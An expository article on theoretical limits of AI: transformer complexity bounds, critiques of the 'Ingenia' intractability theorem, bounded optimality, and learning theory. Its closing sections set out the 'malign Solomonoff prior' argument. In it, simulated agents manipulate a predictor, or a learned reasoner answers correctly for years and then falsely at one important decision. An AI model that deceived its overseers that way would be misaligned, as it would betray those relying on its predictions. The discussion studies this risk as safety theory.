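The equality with P also implies that, if P differs from NP, no transformer can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem by writing a polynomial number of tokens. Even a low-degree polynomial can require a lot of computation, since $n^2$ steps on an input of 10,000 tokens take 100 million passes through the model.

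### Padding, loops and more layers

Two other methods add computation without written reasoning. Padding appends blank tokens to the input, and the model can use their vectors as workspace. Looping runs the same layers several times before the model answers.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. The 2022 theorem had shown only that they can solve no problems outside TC0. Padded transformers therefore cannot solve the cup problem if TC0 differs from NC1, because padding adds parallel work and the problem needs sequential steps. With padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops, transformers solve exactly the problems in $\mathrm{TC}^d$.

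*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows as $\log n$ can solve both the cup problem and network connectivity. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can match any transformer that writes its steps without randomness, using the same number of iterations. With about $\log n$ iterations, looping is stronger under the usual assumptions, because a transformer that writes so few tokens stays in TC0.

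Loops only partly replace long written reasoning. For every fixed $d$, $\mathrm{TC}^d$ contains only problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Researchers do not expect it to contain P-complete problems, such as checking the "if A and B, then C" rules. A model can solve these problems with polynomially many written steps. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as giving a model more workspace and looping as giving it more sequential depth.

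Many expressivity theorems depend on details of the model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists attention type, position encoding, normalization and precision among the choices that can change the result. Padding removes much of this sensitivity. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that depth and precision are the main factors for padded transformers, with constant precision limiting them to $\mathrm{AC}^d$ and growing precision giving $\mathrm{TC}^d$.

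### Tests on trained models

The clearest tests train small transformers on tasks of known complexity. One task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* is composing permutations, the general form of the cup problem. Networks that wrote out the partial compositions did much better than networks that answered directly, especially when they had few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* varied the depth and found that the number of layers a network needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory, even though the theory is about the best possible weights rather than the weights training finds.

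Evidence from large language models is harder to interpret. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test of Codex, an early code-writing model, on programs that chain simple text operations. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, which the paper treats as evidence of a limit on sequential depth. But Codex wrote its programs one token at a time, so the single-pass bound does not apply to the whole answer. A model that got each operation wrong independently, with a probability of one-half to two-thirds, would show the same decline. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems that require longer chains of dependent steps, but the same objection applies.

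*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* also claims, too broadly, that transformers provably cannot compute parity at any scale. It cites a theorem by Michael Hahn that covers only hard attention, which looks at a single best-matching position, and soft attention under additional conditions. Parity is in TC0, so a padded transformer with enough precision can compute it. The poor results of trained transformers on parity must therefore come from the weights that training produces, not from a general limit on what transformers can compute.

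Merrill and Sabharwal suggested also using such experiments to learn about the problems themselves. If a transformer trained on a supposedly hard problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, that would hint that the problem is in TC0. The hint would be weak, because any experiment covers only finitely many input lengths.

### What the bounds mean for models in use

The TC0 bound applies to any weights that training could produce, so where the separations hold, no weights can give exact single-pass solutions on all sufficiently long inputs. The positive results are less informative about trained models because they show that suitable weights exist, but not that any training method will find them.

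It is unclear how long a list of cup moves must be to count as "sufficiently long." Suppose a transformer needs four more layers each time the list doubles. A model with 100 layers could then handle $2^{25}$ moves, or about 34 million, far more than the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a real context window. If such a model failed on 1,000 moves, the theorem would not explain why. A reply to readers on Computational Complexity (2025) similarly argues that asymptotic results are hard to match with real networks and that even a "shallow" network now has hundreds of layers.

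The circuits in the proof are also far too large to be much use for understanding a particular model. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so the lookup circuit for a function of that vector could need $2^{65536}$ gates. A circuit that followed the network's arithmetic step by step would be much smaller, but the theorem does not give the smallest circuit.

The single-pass bound applies to each token separately. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof explicitly excludes models that read their own earlier output, as current reasoning models do. A model that can run code does not have to write out the intermediate steps. It can write a ten-line program for the cup problem that works for a thousand moves or a million. The relevant limits are then those of the computer that runs the program.

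## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

The circuit bounds on transformers apply even to the best possible weights, so they leave open whether training can find good ones. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to settle that question for human-like AI. It presents a proof that no practical method can learn to behave even roughly like a person from examples of human behaviour. The result is called the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer in the paper's thought experiment. The theorem is correct under a standard assumption, but it concerns learning from arbitrary sources of data, and nothing in the proof connects it to human behaviour.

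### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia, an engineer, wants to build an AI from examples, each of which pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and contain no errors. The engineer can draw more at will and use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

A situation is a string of $n$ bits. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. The problem is then:

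- **Given:** a whole number $K$ and a way of sampling from $\mathcal{D}$.
- **Task:** find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$ over the sampling, satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\bigl[A(s)\in B_s\bigr]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the success rate of random guessing. $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ can be any non-negligible functions, meaning that for some constant $d$ they are at least $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough.

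This is a very low standard. Suppose situations have 100 bits, the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", one of them is right in each situation, and both functions equal $1/n^2$. The AI then needs to be right only 50.01% of the time, and the learning method needs to produce such an AI only once in 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues also accept, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists. They allow every candidate algorithm to be fast, so the difficulty is in finding the algorithm rather than running it.

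### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are pairs of an $n$-bit string $x$ and a single bit $y$, and we know in advance that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$.
2. No program of size at most $k$, however slow, is right with a probability above $\tfrac12+2^{-n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

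The task is to decide which case holds. For $n=100$ and $c=0.1$, the margin in the second case is about $10^{-19}$, so the two cases are almost as far apart as possible. Even so, Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling them apart is NP-hard under randomized reductions. A fast randomized algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so the Ingenia theorem depends on this assumption too.

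Now suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run the method on the given data with $K=k$, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the highest score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program is noticeably better than chance, and "chance" otherwise.

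In the first case, with the figures above, the chance that all of 50,000 runs fail is less than 1%. A few billion test samples per run are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50.01% from 50%. These numbers are large but grow only polynomially with $n$. In the second case, the method cannot output a program that passes the test, because no program of the permitted size is noticeably better than chance. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

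### The conclusions about real AI

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem to reject the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, is inevitable in the near future. They argue that this claim requires a practical procedure for finding AGI, and that the theorem rules this out. They also conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual use but fails careful tests. They extend this to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building the capacities separately would not help because combining them would be intractable.

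Some of these conclusions would not follow even if the theorem were about human behaviour. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a fast method can still solve some instances, and the theorem does not imply that every AI produced in practice has failed. The paper also describes such systems as "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can fit that description and still be very accurate. There are about $10^{301}$ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is right in 99.9% of them is wrong in about $10^{298}$.

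### Two meanings of one symbol

Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings in the argument. In the informal discussion it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. The reduction needs the second meaning because it runs the learning method on data from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those data.

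Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. In data from chess games, for example, almost all moves are legal, which excludes most conceivable distributions in advance.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, with the photographs as the situations and the labels as the behaviours. No step of the proof changes, because no step uses any fact about people. The proof would therefore also show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

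Guerzhoy's second example is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This rule is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the proof would apply to it in the same way. The example therefore avoids a possible objection to using ImageNet, which is that ImageNet is a limited collection while the theorem concerns situations of growing complexity.

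The reduction is valid if AI-by-Learning means learning from any samplable distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix defines it that way. The inference from this general problem to human behaviour fails. He compares it to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulas are easy because of their structure, such as those in which every condition has only two parts. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would have to show that its particular structure makes it hard.

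The idealized conditions do not fix the argument, because the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, so the real problem must be at least as hard. But their idealization makes the problem easier in some ways and harder in another, since it requires the method to work on every distribution instead of one.

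### The theorem that remains

Without the claim about people, the theorem is that, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all of NP, no polynomial-time method can take samples from an arbitrary efficiently samplable source and find a program within a given size limit that beats chance whenever a perfect one exists. Guerzhoy regards the general point, that some easily computed functions are not learnable, as well known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Hirahara had already stated a closely related result about finding such programs as a corollary of his own theorem.

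The problem's hardness depends on the size limit $K$. In Hirahara's hard instances, the perfect program computes a linear function, which means it picks out some of the input bits and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, quickly finds a function of this kind that fits the data. For 1,000-bit inputs, the resulting program needs at most 1,000 bits to record which input bits to use, plus a fixed amount of code. Deciding whether a much shorter program exists is NP-hard.

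An engineer with a little more memory could therefore learn from these sources easily. Van Rooij and colleagues consider adding memory, and treat it as a new instance of the problem with a larger $K$. The theorem guarantees that hard sources exist for the new limit too, but they are different sources. It does not imply that a source that is hard to learn with a small model stays hard with a bigger one. That matters in practice because real engineers have one kind of data and can change the size of the model.

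Hirahara's theorem also covers learners whose programs exceed the size limit by a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. He reports that a common type of reduction cannot extend NP-hardness to learners without any size limit unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapses, which most researchers think very unlikely. Cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast learner can learn some sources, whatever the size of its program, but those sources involve something like a secret key.

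### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about people would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The paper and van Rooij's public comments emphasize that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, which excludes some unrealistic ones. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is much too weak because it also allows distributions over meaningless strings that no person would produce.

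A more promising approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms, so records of their behaviour could contain data that no fast learner can predict. But few people can carry out a long algorithm in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data include their notes, each step may be easy to learn. If the data leave out the notes, or a secret key, the task becomes hard for an uninteresting reason, since other people could not predict the results either.

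The proof would also have to cover learning methods that suit the data. No method is best for every source of data, but convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, learn quickly from photographs. A method equally suited to human behaviour may or may not exist. Guerzhoy does not claim that one does, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

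Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. This reasonably challenges the broad claim that making human-like minds is infeasible. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. It also relies on a single outcome as evidence of how difficulty grows with problem size.

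### The authors' restatement in 2026

In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the claim in an article for psychologists. They present the intractability of human-level AI as an established result and predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The article's main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection and so adds no support for the step from arbitrary data to human data.

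Most of the article makes a different argument, which does not depend on the theorem. Psychologists have begun to use language models as substitutes for human participants and as theories of the mind, and van Rooij and Guest object that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. According to Radboud University, they give the example of tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone understood what causes them. They also point out that a digital and an analogue clock show the same time by different mechanisms, so a model whose activity correlates with brain activity may still work differently from a brain. These points would hold even if a model imitated people perfectly, but such a model would not be a decoy as the 2024 paper defines it, which is a system that fails to match human behaviour.

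### Older hardness results for training

Researchers have known for decades that training even a tiny neural network can be hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Given a list of labelled examples, it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights classifies all of them correctly.

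Engineers nevertheless routinely train networks with billions of weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible list of examples and requires a perfect fit from exactly three units. With more units, a perfect fit can be easy. For any list of binary inputs without contradictory labels, we can give each positive example its own hidden unit that responds only to that input, and let the output unit fire whenever any hidden unit does. This construction requires no search, and for 10,000 examples it needs at most 10,000 hidden units.

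Such a network has only memorized its examples and outputs "no" for everything else. Doing well on new inputs requires data with some regularity and a training method that tends to find it. Neither Blum and Rivest's theorem nor the Ingenia theorem establishes whether a given data set has such a regularity. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar accordingly treat three questions separately: whether a network can represent a function, whether the available data are enough to identify it, and whether training can find the weights in a reasonable time.

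### Conditions under which a hardness result sets no cap

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern responds to the more general argument that AI can never be much more capable than people because most interesting problems are computationally hard. The essay lists seven ways around a hardness result, roughly from least to most important in practice. Only some of them help against the Ingenia theorem.

| Way around | Example | Does it help against the Ingenia theorem? |
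|---|---|---|
| The result may be wrong, inapplicable or based on a false conjecture | P might equal NP | Possibly, since the theorem assumes that NP has no fast randomized algorithms |
| Use randomness | repeat a randomized algorithm until errors are very rare | No, the theorem already covers randomized methods |
| Do well on typical inputs | exact shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities | Yes, human behaviour need not be a worst case |
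| Specialize | sorting numbers faster than any method that only compares items | Yes, the method has to learn only from human data |
| Accept an approximate answer | a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest | No, the theorem already rules out being slightly better than chance |
| Change the problem | floor markings that guide warehouse robots | Yes, if the aim is to get work done instead of imitating people |
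| Solve problems that people cannot or will not solve | working out where a photograph was taken | Yes, for the same reason |

*Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Difficulty can grow at the same rate for two systems even if one is a thousand times faster or has a thousand times as much hardware. If the time required grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousandfold advantage allows problems about 32 times as large. If the time doubles with each added element, as AIXItl's does with each bit of program length, the same advantage allows only about ten more elements. How much the advantage matters therefore depends on the growth rate and on how much a slightly better solution is worth.

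The essay also quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains as much as computers. To outperform people, an AI would only need imperfect methods that are better than theirs, not a fast algorithm for every NP problem.

### What current systems can refute

Trained systems now do things that many people expected only from fast algorithms for NP problems. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) called this situation "Optiland", in which we get most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption remains secure. Since then, OpenAI has released AI-generated proofs of the unique games conjecture and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, as Aaronson has reported on his blog.

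These achievements cannot refute the Ingenia theorem, because it is a conditional statement about all samplable distributions and is compatible with success on any number of particular tasks. The definition of "non-negligible" also concerns behavior as $n$ grows without limit, so no finite set of tests could determine whether a method meets the formal standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems fail even the low standard of beating chance and do not approximate human behaviour at all. The evidence counts against this. Almost every random string of 25 characters is gibberish, so guessing has almost no chance of producing a short, human-like answer to an everyday question. A system that gives such an answer one time in a hundred is already far above chance, and current language models do much better than that. Careful tests may still find many differences between models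 and people, as the paper says they do, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still imitate them far better than chance. These differences therefore do not support applying the theorem to real AI.

Mathematical discoveries are a different kind of evidence, because the formal problem measures only how closely a system matches human behaviour. A chess program that beats every human player may be poor at predicting the moves people make. Similarly, an AI that proves a theorem no person could prove might do badly at AI-by-Learning. The paper refers to "human-like or human-level" AI throughout, but its definition covers only human-like AI. Even a valid proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would not establish any limit on how well they can do mathematics, write software or play chess.

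## Whether an ideal too costly to run can describe a trained system

The Ingenia theorem is one of several attempts to draw conclusions about real AI from an idealized problem. Researchers disagree about how much such idealizations can explain when no machine can run them. Some want to work out first what a reasoner with unlimited computing power should do. Others think limits on time and memory shape reasoning so much that little can be learned from the unlimited case.

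### Starting from unlimited computing power

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein defended the first approach in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Soares illustrated it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Its designers needed many further ideas, but Shannon had given them a definite procedure to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought much of AI safety was still where chess was in Poe's time, because nobody could write the right program even for an unlimited computer.

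Some results also carry over from unlimited reasoners to limited ones as a matter of logic. If no agent can do well on a task however much it computes, no trained network can either. For example, Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action decides all later rewards, and no agent can be sure of doing well in both. Successes do not necessarily carry over. Solomonoff induction can learn to predict a secure pseudorandom generator, but a practical network cannot.

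### Starting from limited resources

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence, like momentum, has a simple and precise theory. He thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists can define fitness in general terms, but how fit an animal is depends on details of its body and habitat that no short formula covers.

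This is an analogy, and the experiments on small transformers give some support to each side. The transformers closely matched exact Bayesian predictions on familiar data, which suggests that a precise theory can work. But they failed on longer sequences, probably because of how they encode positions, and no theory of ideal prediction covers that kind of detail.

Aaronson made a more technical case in a 2011 essay on complexity and philosophy. If a judge types up to 1,000 characters to a machine, at about five bits each, there are around $10^{1500}$ possible inputs, and a table with a good reply to each would pass the Turing test. Computability theory therefore cannot rule out a machine that converses like a person. The open question was about resources, namely whether a program small enough to build could do it.

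Aaronson also argued that assuming unlimited reasoning removes distinctions we need. When he wrote, the largest known prime was $2^{43{,}112{,}609}-1$. The phrase "the next prime after that one" picks out exactly one number, but nobody would say we know that number in the same sense, since nobody could write out its digits. A reasoner with unlimited time could compute the digits from either description, so a theory of such reasoners cannot express the difference.

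### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a compromise in 1995. They replaced the perfect agent with the best program that a particular machine can run:

$$\ell_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the expected performance of program $\ell$ running on $M$ in environment $E$. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the program calculates. They called this property bounded optimality.

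Suppose a mail-sorting machine has half a second to read each address. A quick method takes 0.1 seconds and reads 90% of addresses correctly, and a careful one takes 1 second and reads 99%. The best program uses the quick method. On a processor three times as fast, the careful method finishes in time, so the best program uses it instead.

Because the exact optimum depends so much on the hardware, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard that makes general results possible. A program meets it if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program for the original machine, with the same $k$ for all sufficiently complex environments. For example, a program that does not know its deadline can run a method with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the deadline arrives just before 15 seconds have passed, the last finished run is the 4-second one.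 A machine four times as fast would therefore always make up for not knowing the deadline.

Training resembles this definition more than it resembles AIXI, because it searches for weights that do well on a fixed architecture. But the definition provides no way to find the best program, and Blum and Rivest's theorem shows that the search can be intractable even for three artificial neurons. The definition also doesn't specify the best program's internal structure, so it yields few predictions about a particular network.

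Iris van Rooij set a stricter condition for theories of the human mind in 2008. Her tractable cognition thesis rejects any theory under which a mental capacity would need more computation than people have available. It allows polynomial-time computations, and also those whose running time grows exponentially only in a quantity that stays small in ordinary situations. For example, deciding whether 10 points can touch every link in a network of 1,000 points takes roughly $2^{10}\times1{,}000$ steps, or about a million, even though this problem, called vertex cover, is NP-hard in general.

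Applied to AI, the thesis would rule out the claim that a network literally calculates a mixture over all programs. It would allow the weaker claim that the network's outputs match such a mixture on certain data, but anyone making it would have to identify what makes those data easy. The thesis does not depend on the Ingenia theorem, which van Rooij and colleagues published much later.

### Theories that lost their hold without being wrong

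Cole Wyeth argues that first computability theory and then learning theory stopped being good guides to AI, although their theorems remained true. His first case is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent set of axioms that a program can list will prove every truth of arithmetic. From this, J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose concluded that mathematicians must do something no machine can. Wyeth thought it was too early to call them empirically wrong, but he expected they would turn out to be. AI-generated proofs since then, such as OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, support his expectation.

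Wyeth looks for the mistake in how logicians pictured computers, as fixed programs working alone. Mathematicians choose their axioms partly from experience of the world, and a machine connected to sensors or the internet can draw on experience too. He also thinks it important that logicians did not study learning, particularly methods that sometimes fail. They required an algorithm to be right every time, whereas a learner usually succeeds but can fail when its data is misleading. He rejects the explanation that they imagined only small, tidy inputs, because one of the field's earliest results was a universal machine, which takes whole programs as input.

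Computational learning theory, which grew out of Valiant's work in the 1980s, does allow occasional failure, but it proves guarantees for learning methods that people have designed and can understand. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but nobody designs the resulting network, which is itself a learner that picks up new tasks from its prompt. Wyeth compares this network to a huge circuit, and theorists can prove very little about what circuits of a given size cannot do. He suspects that some compact circuits work for reasons that have no short proof, so he is more hopeful about a theory of pretraining than about an explanation of how trained networks work inside.

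Pretraining also changes the significance of Legg's theorem that a very general predictor must be a long program. Wyeth takes the theorem to rule out a simple, general and powerful method that learns only as it predicts. A language model avoids this obstacle because it has absorbed billions of bits from data before anyone uses it. Similarly, a short program could read the first part of its input as the description of another learner and then run that learner, which may succeed on a sequence designed to make the short program alone fail.

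The finished network still predicts some sequence badly, but a description of that sequence would normally have to include the network's weights, and there is no reason to expect ordinary data to be built against one particular network. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth questions the related hope that a beautiful, readable algorithm for intelligence would ensure safety. What such an algorithm learned might be complex even if its core were simple.

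Wyeth thinks Bayesian theory may still describe such systems from the outside. We would calculate the best possible performance on a decision problem and assume that a sufficiently advanced system achieves it. He calls this a retreat, because it gives up on explaining how training produces the system. The approach also fails if training leaves the system with goals other than those it was trained for. So far it has worked best for small networks on artificial data, but the language models that Falck and colleagues tested violated a basic condition of Bayesian prediction.

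### Replies to Wyeth

Several readers accepted Wyeth's history but not the pessimism. One argued that learning theory's bounds are useless for real networks because theorists have concentrated on worst cases, and that a better theory would identify which solutions occupy the largest share of possible weight settings. Singular learning theory studies this question, and if it succeeds, trained networks would be less mysterious than Wyeth expects.

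Another reader thought the original mistake was to ask what a machine could do without limits, since almost everything becomes trivial under that assumption. Wyeth answered that this does not explain where Lucas and Penrose went wrong, because their argument was not about resources. The reader then replied, more convincingly, that Gödel's theorem rules out a program that proves every truth of arithmetic, but not one that proves the theorems mathematicians care about. If so, Lucas and Penrose misapplied the theorem from the start, and their failure is weak evidence against computability theory as a whole.

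Another dispute concerned how complex a learner has to be. One argument was that if the laws of physics have a short description, a short and readable program might be able to learn the whole world. Wyeth replied that a learner sees only a stream of observations from one place, and that describing this stream requires information about where the learner is as well as about the laws.

### A prediction that depends on running time

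Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents inside simulated universes could control what Solomonoff induction predicts. Xu detailed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It can be used to test what happens to a conclusion about an ideal reasoner when the computing budget changes. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict a camera's readings and will base an important decision on the result.

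1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
2. A civilization in one of these universes discovers how simple its physics is. It realizes that some part of its universe may be serving as the output of a program in somebody's Solomonoff induction.
3. It simulates other universes to find out who uses the method for important decisions and what they have observed.
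4. It arranges matter so that the likely output matches those observations. The program now fits the camera's data and keeps its weight in the prior.
5. When the decision arrives, the civilization changes the output to favour the choice it prefers.

The scheme adds nothing to the program's length because it follows from the simple laws. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough. The low figures come from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. Xu allows about 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the instruction to read a particular cell. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small could lead to intelligent life.

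The rival program contains the laws of our universe and instructions for finding the camera. Christiano's civilization has an advantage in finding the camera because it can ignore cases where it has nothing to gain. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the civilization's weight there by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which is equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits of program length.

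*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the civilization cannot know which part of its universe is the output. Suppose the program has 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence does not improve a blind guess. Christiano replied that the civilization can ignore outputs it cannot influence and try many of the others at once. He added that a program would need a lot of extra machinery to read data from an ordinary camera.

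Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought an ideal predictor would give each hypothesis the weight it deserved. He partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the world, so it needs extra bits to explain why its data come from a robot's sensors and not from the inside of a star. Simulators would be interested only in decision makers, so their program can omit many of these bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior cannot be manipulated in practice, partly because a program loses weight whenever it predicts interference that does not occur.

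### What a time limit does to the argument

The argument needs unlimited running time in two places. The program must simulate a universe until a civilization develops, and that civilization must then simulate other universes. Christiano imagines the civilization spending "a billion billion years of effort" on this. The Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time. The simpler speed prior $S_{Kt}$ divides a program's weight by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding one bit to the program's length would.

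| Steps the program needs | Penalty under $S_{Kt}$ | With a fixed limit of $10^{20}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | 40 bits | included |
| $3\times10^{25}$ | 85 bits | excluded |
| $10^{100}$ | 332 bits | excluded |

A billion billion years is about $3\times10^{25}$ seconds. Even if each step of the program simulated a full second of the civilization's work, the penalty of 85 bits would exceed the advantage of 30 to 40 bits. A real simulation would need far more steps.

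But the other programs are also penalized for running time, and one that simulates our own universe from the beginning is extremely slow. A fast shortcut avoids the penalty, but if its description is 1,000 bits longer, it still has less weight than a simulation that takes $10^{100}$ steps. A logarithmic penalty therefore makes manipulation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Xu leaves open the possibility that a universe with unusually fast agents would dominate the speed prior.

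Every predictor that anyone runs has a fixed limit, which excludes the literal simulation. A discussion of Wyeth's 2025 post considers Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of at most $N$ bits and $T$ steps. This version still makes only a few more errors than the best program within those limits. However, the limits would normally also exclude the true laws of physics, because simulating our universe takes so much computation. The predictor would then have to rely on shortcuts, and a shortcut might be a reasoning program with its own aims.

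A program could predict correctly for years and then give one false answer about an important decision. The error bound does not rule this out, because it limits the number of errors but not their timing. Critics found the same weakness in logical induction. The penalty for the false answer might be only a few bits.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that the simulation is not essential. A capable agent could reason in general terms about which civilizations are likely to run simulations and what they would want. It might conclude that it is probably inside one and act to please the simulators. Kosoy thinks this requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning ability. Time penalties would then not remove the danger, and it could affect neural networks. Matolcsi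 agrees in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction.

One reader doubted that such speculation could ever justify 95% confidence. Kosoy replied that it might if it explained precise facts about physics that had no other explanation, such as the values of certain constants.

Christiano's claim depends on the lengths of programs, so mathematics could in principle settle it, whereas Kosoy's version for limited agents depends on what a trained system would come to believe, which the Solomonoff prior does not determine. It is also uncertain whether networks prefer simplicity in the form the argument requires. Mingard and colleagues found that randomly initialized networks favour repetitive functions, but a short program can simulate a universe and produce output that is not repetitive.

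### Putting cost into the theory

Kosoy's own research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts from AIXI and tries to repair it. One aim is a "frugal" universal prior, broad enough to describe a complicated world but restricted enough for efficient planning. Existing methods can plan efficiently when an environment has few states, but realistic environments have too many. A hundred objects with ten possible conditions each have $10^{100}$ combined states. If the objects don't interact and their rewards add up, an agent can plan for each separately and consider only 1,000 states. Kosoy is looking for a language that describes environments using this kind of structure, with separate parts and timescales. For one candidate language, an agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

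An environment can be slow to learn even if its description is short and every mistake is reversible. Kosoy's example is an environment that gives a reward only after the agent enters a password. A random 40-bit password adds only about 40 bits to the description, and the agent can try again after each failure, but it needs about 550 billion attempts on average. No amount of computing power reduces this number, so it applies to trained systems as much as to ideal ones.

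An agent with limited resources also cannot include an exact model of the world among its hypotheses. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach therefore allows hypotheses that specify only some features of the environment. The agent then prepares for the worst case that fits each hypothesis. Kosoy considers it plausible that neural networks already learn according to something like a frugal universal prior. If that were proved, the theory would describe trained networks directly, but Kosoy says most of the work on the agenda is still to be done.

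Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, instead calculates how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement. There are $N$ agents and $M$ tasks, and each task has up to $D$ possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of a task's value differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with a total probability of failure of at most $\delta$. Nayebi proves that unlimited reasoners can do this with a number of messages of order

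$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

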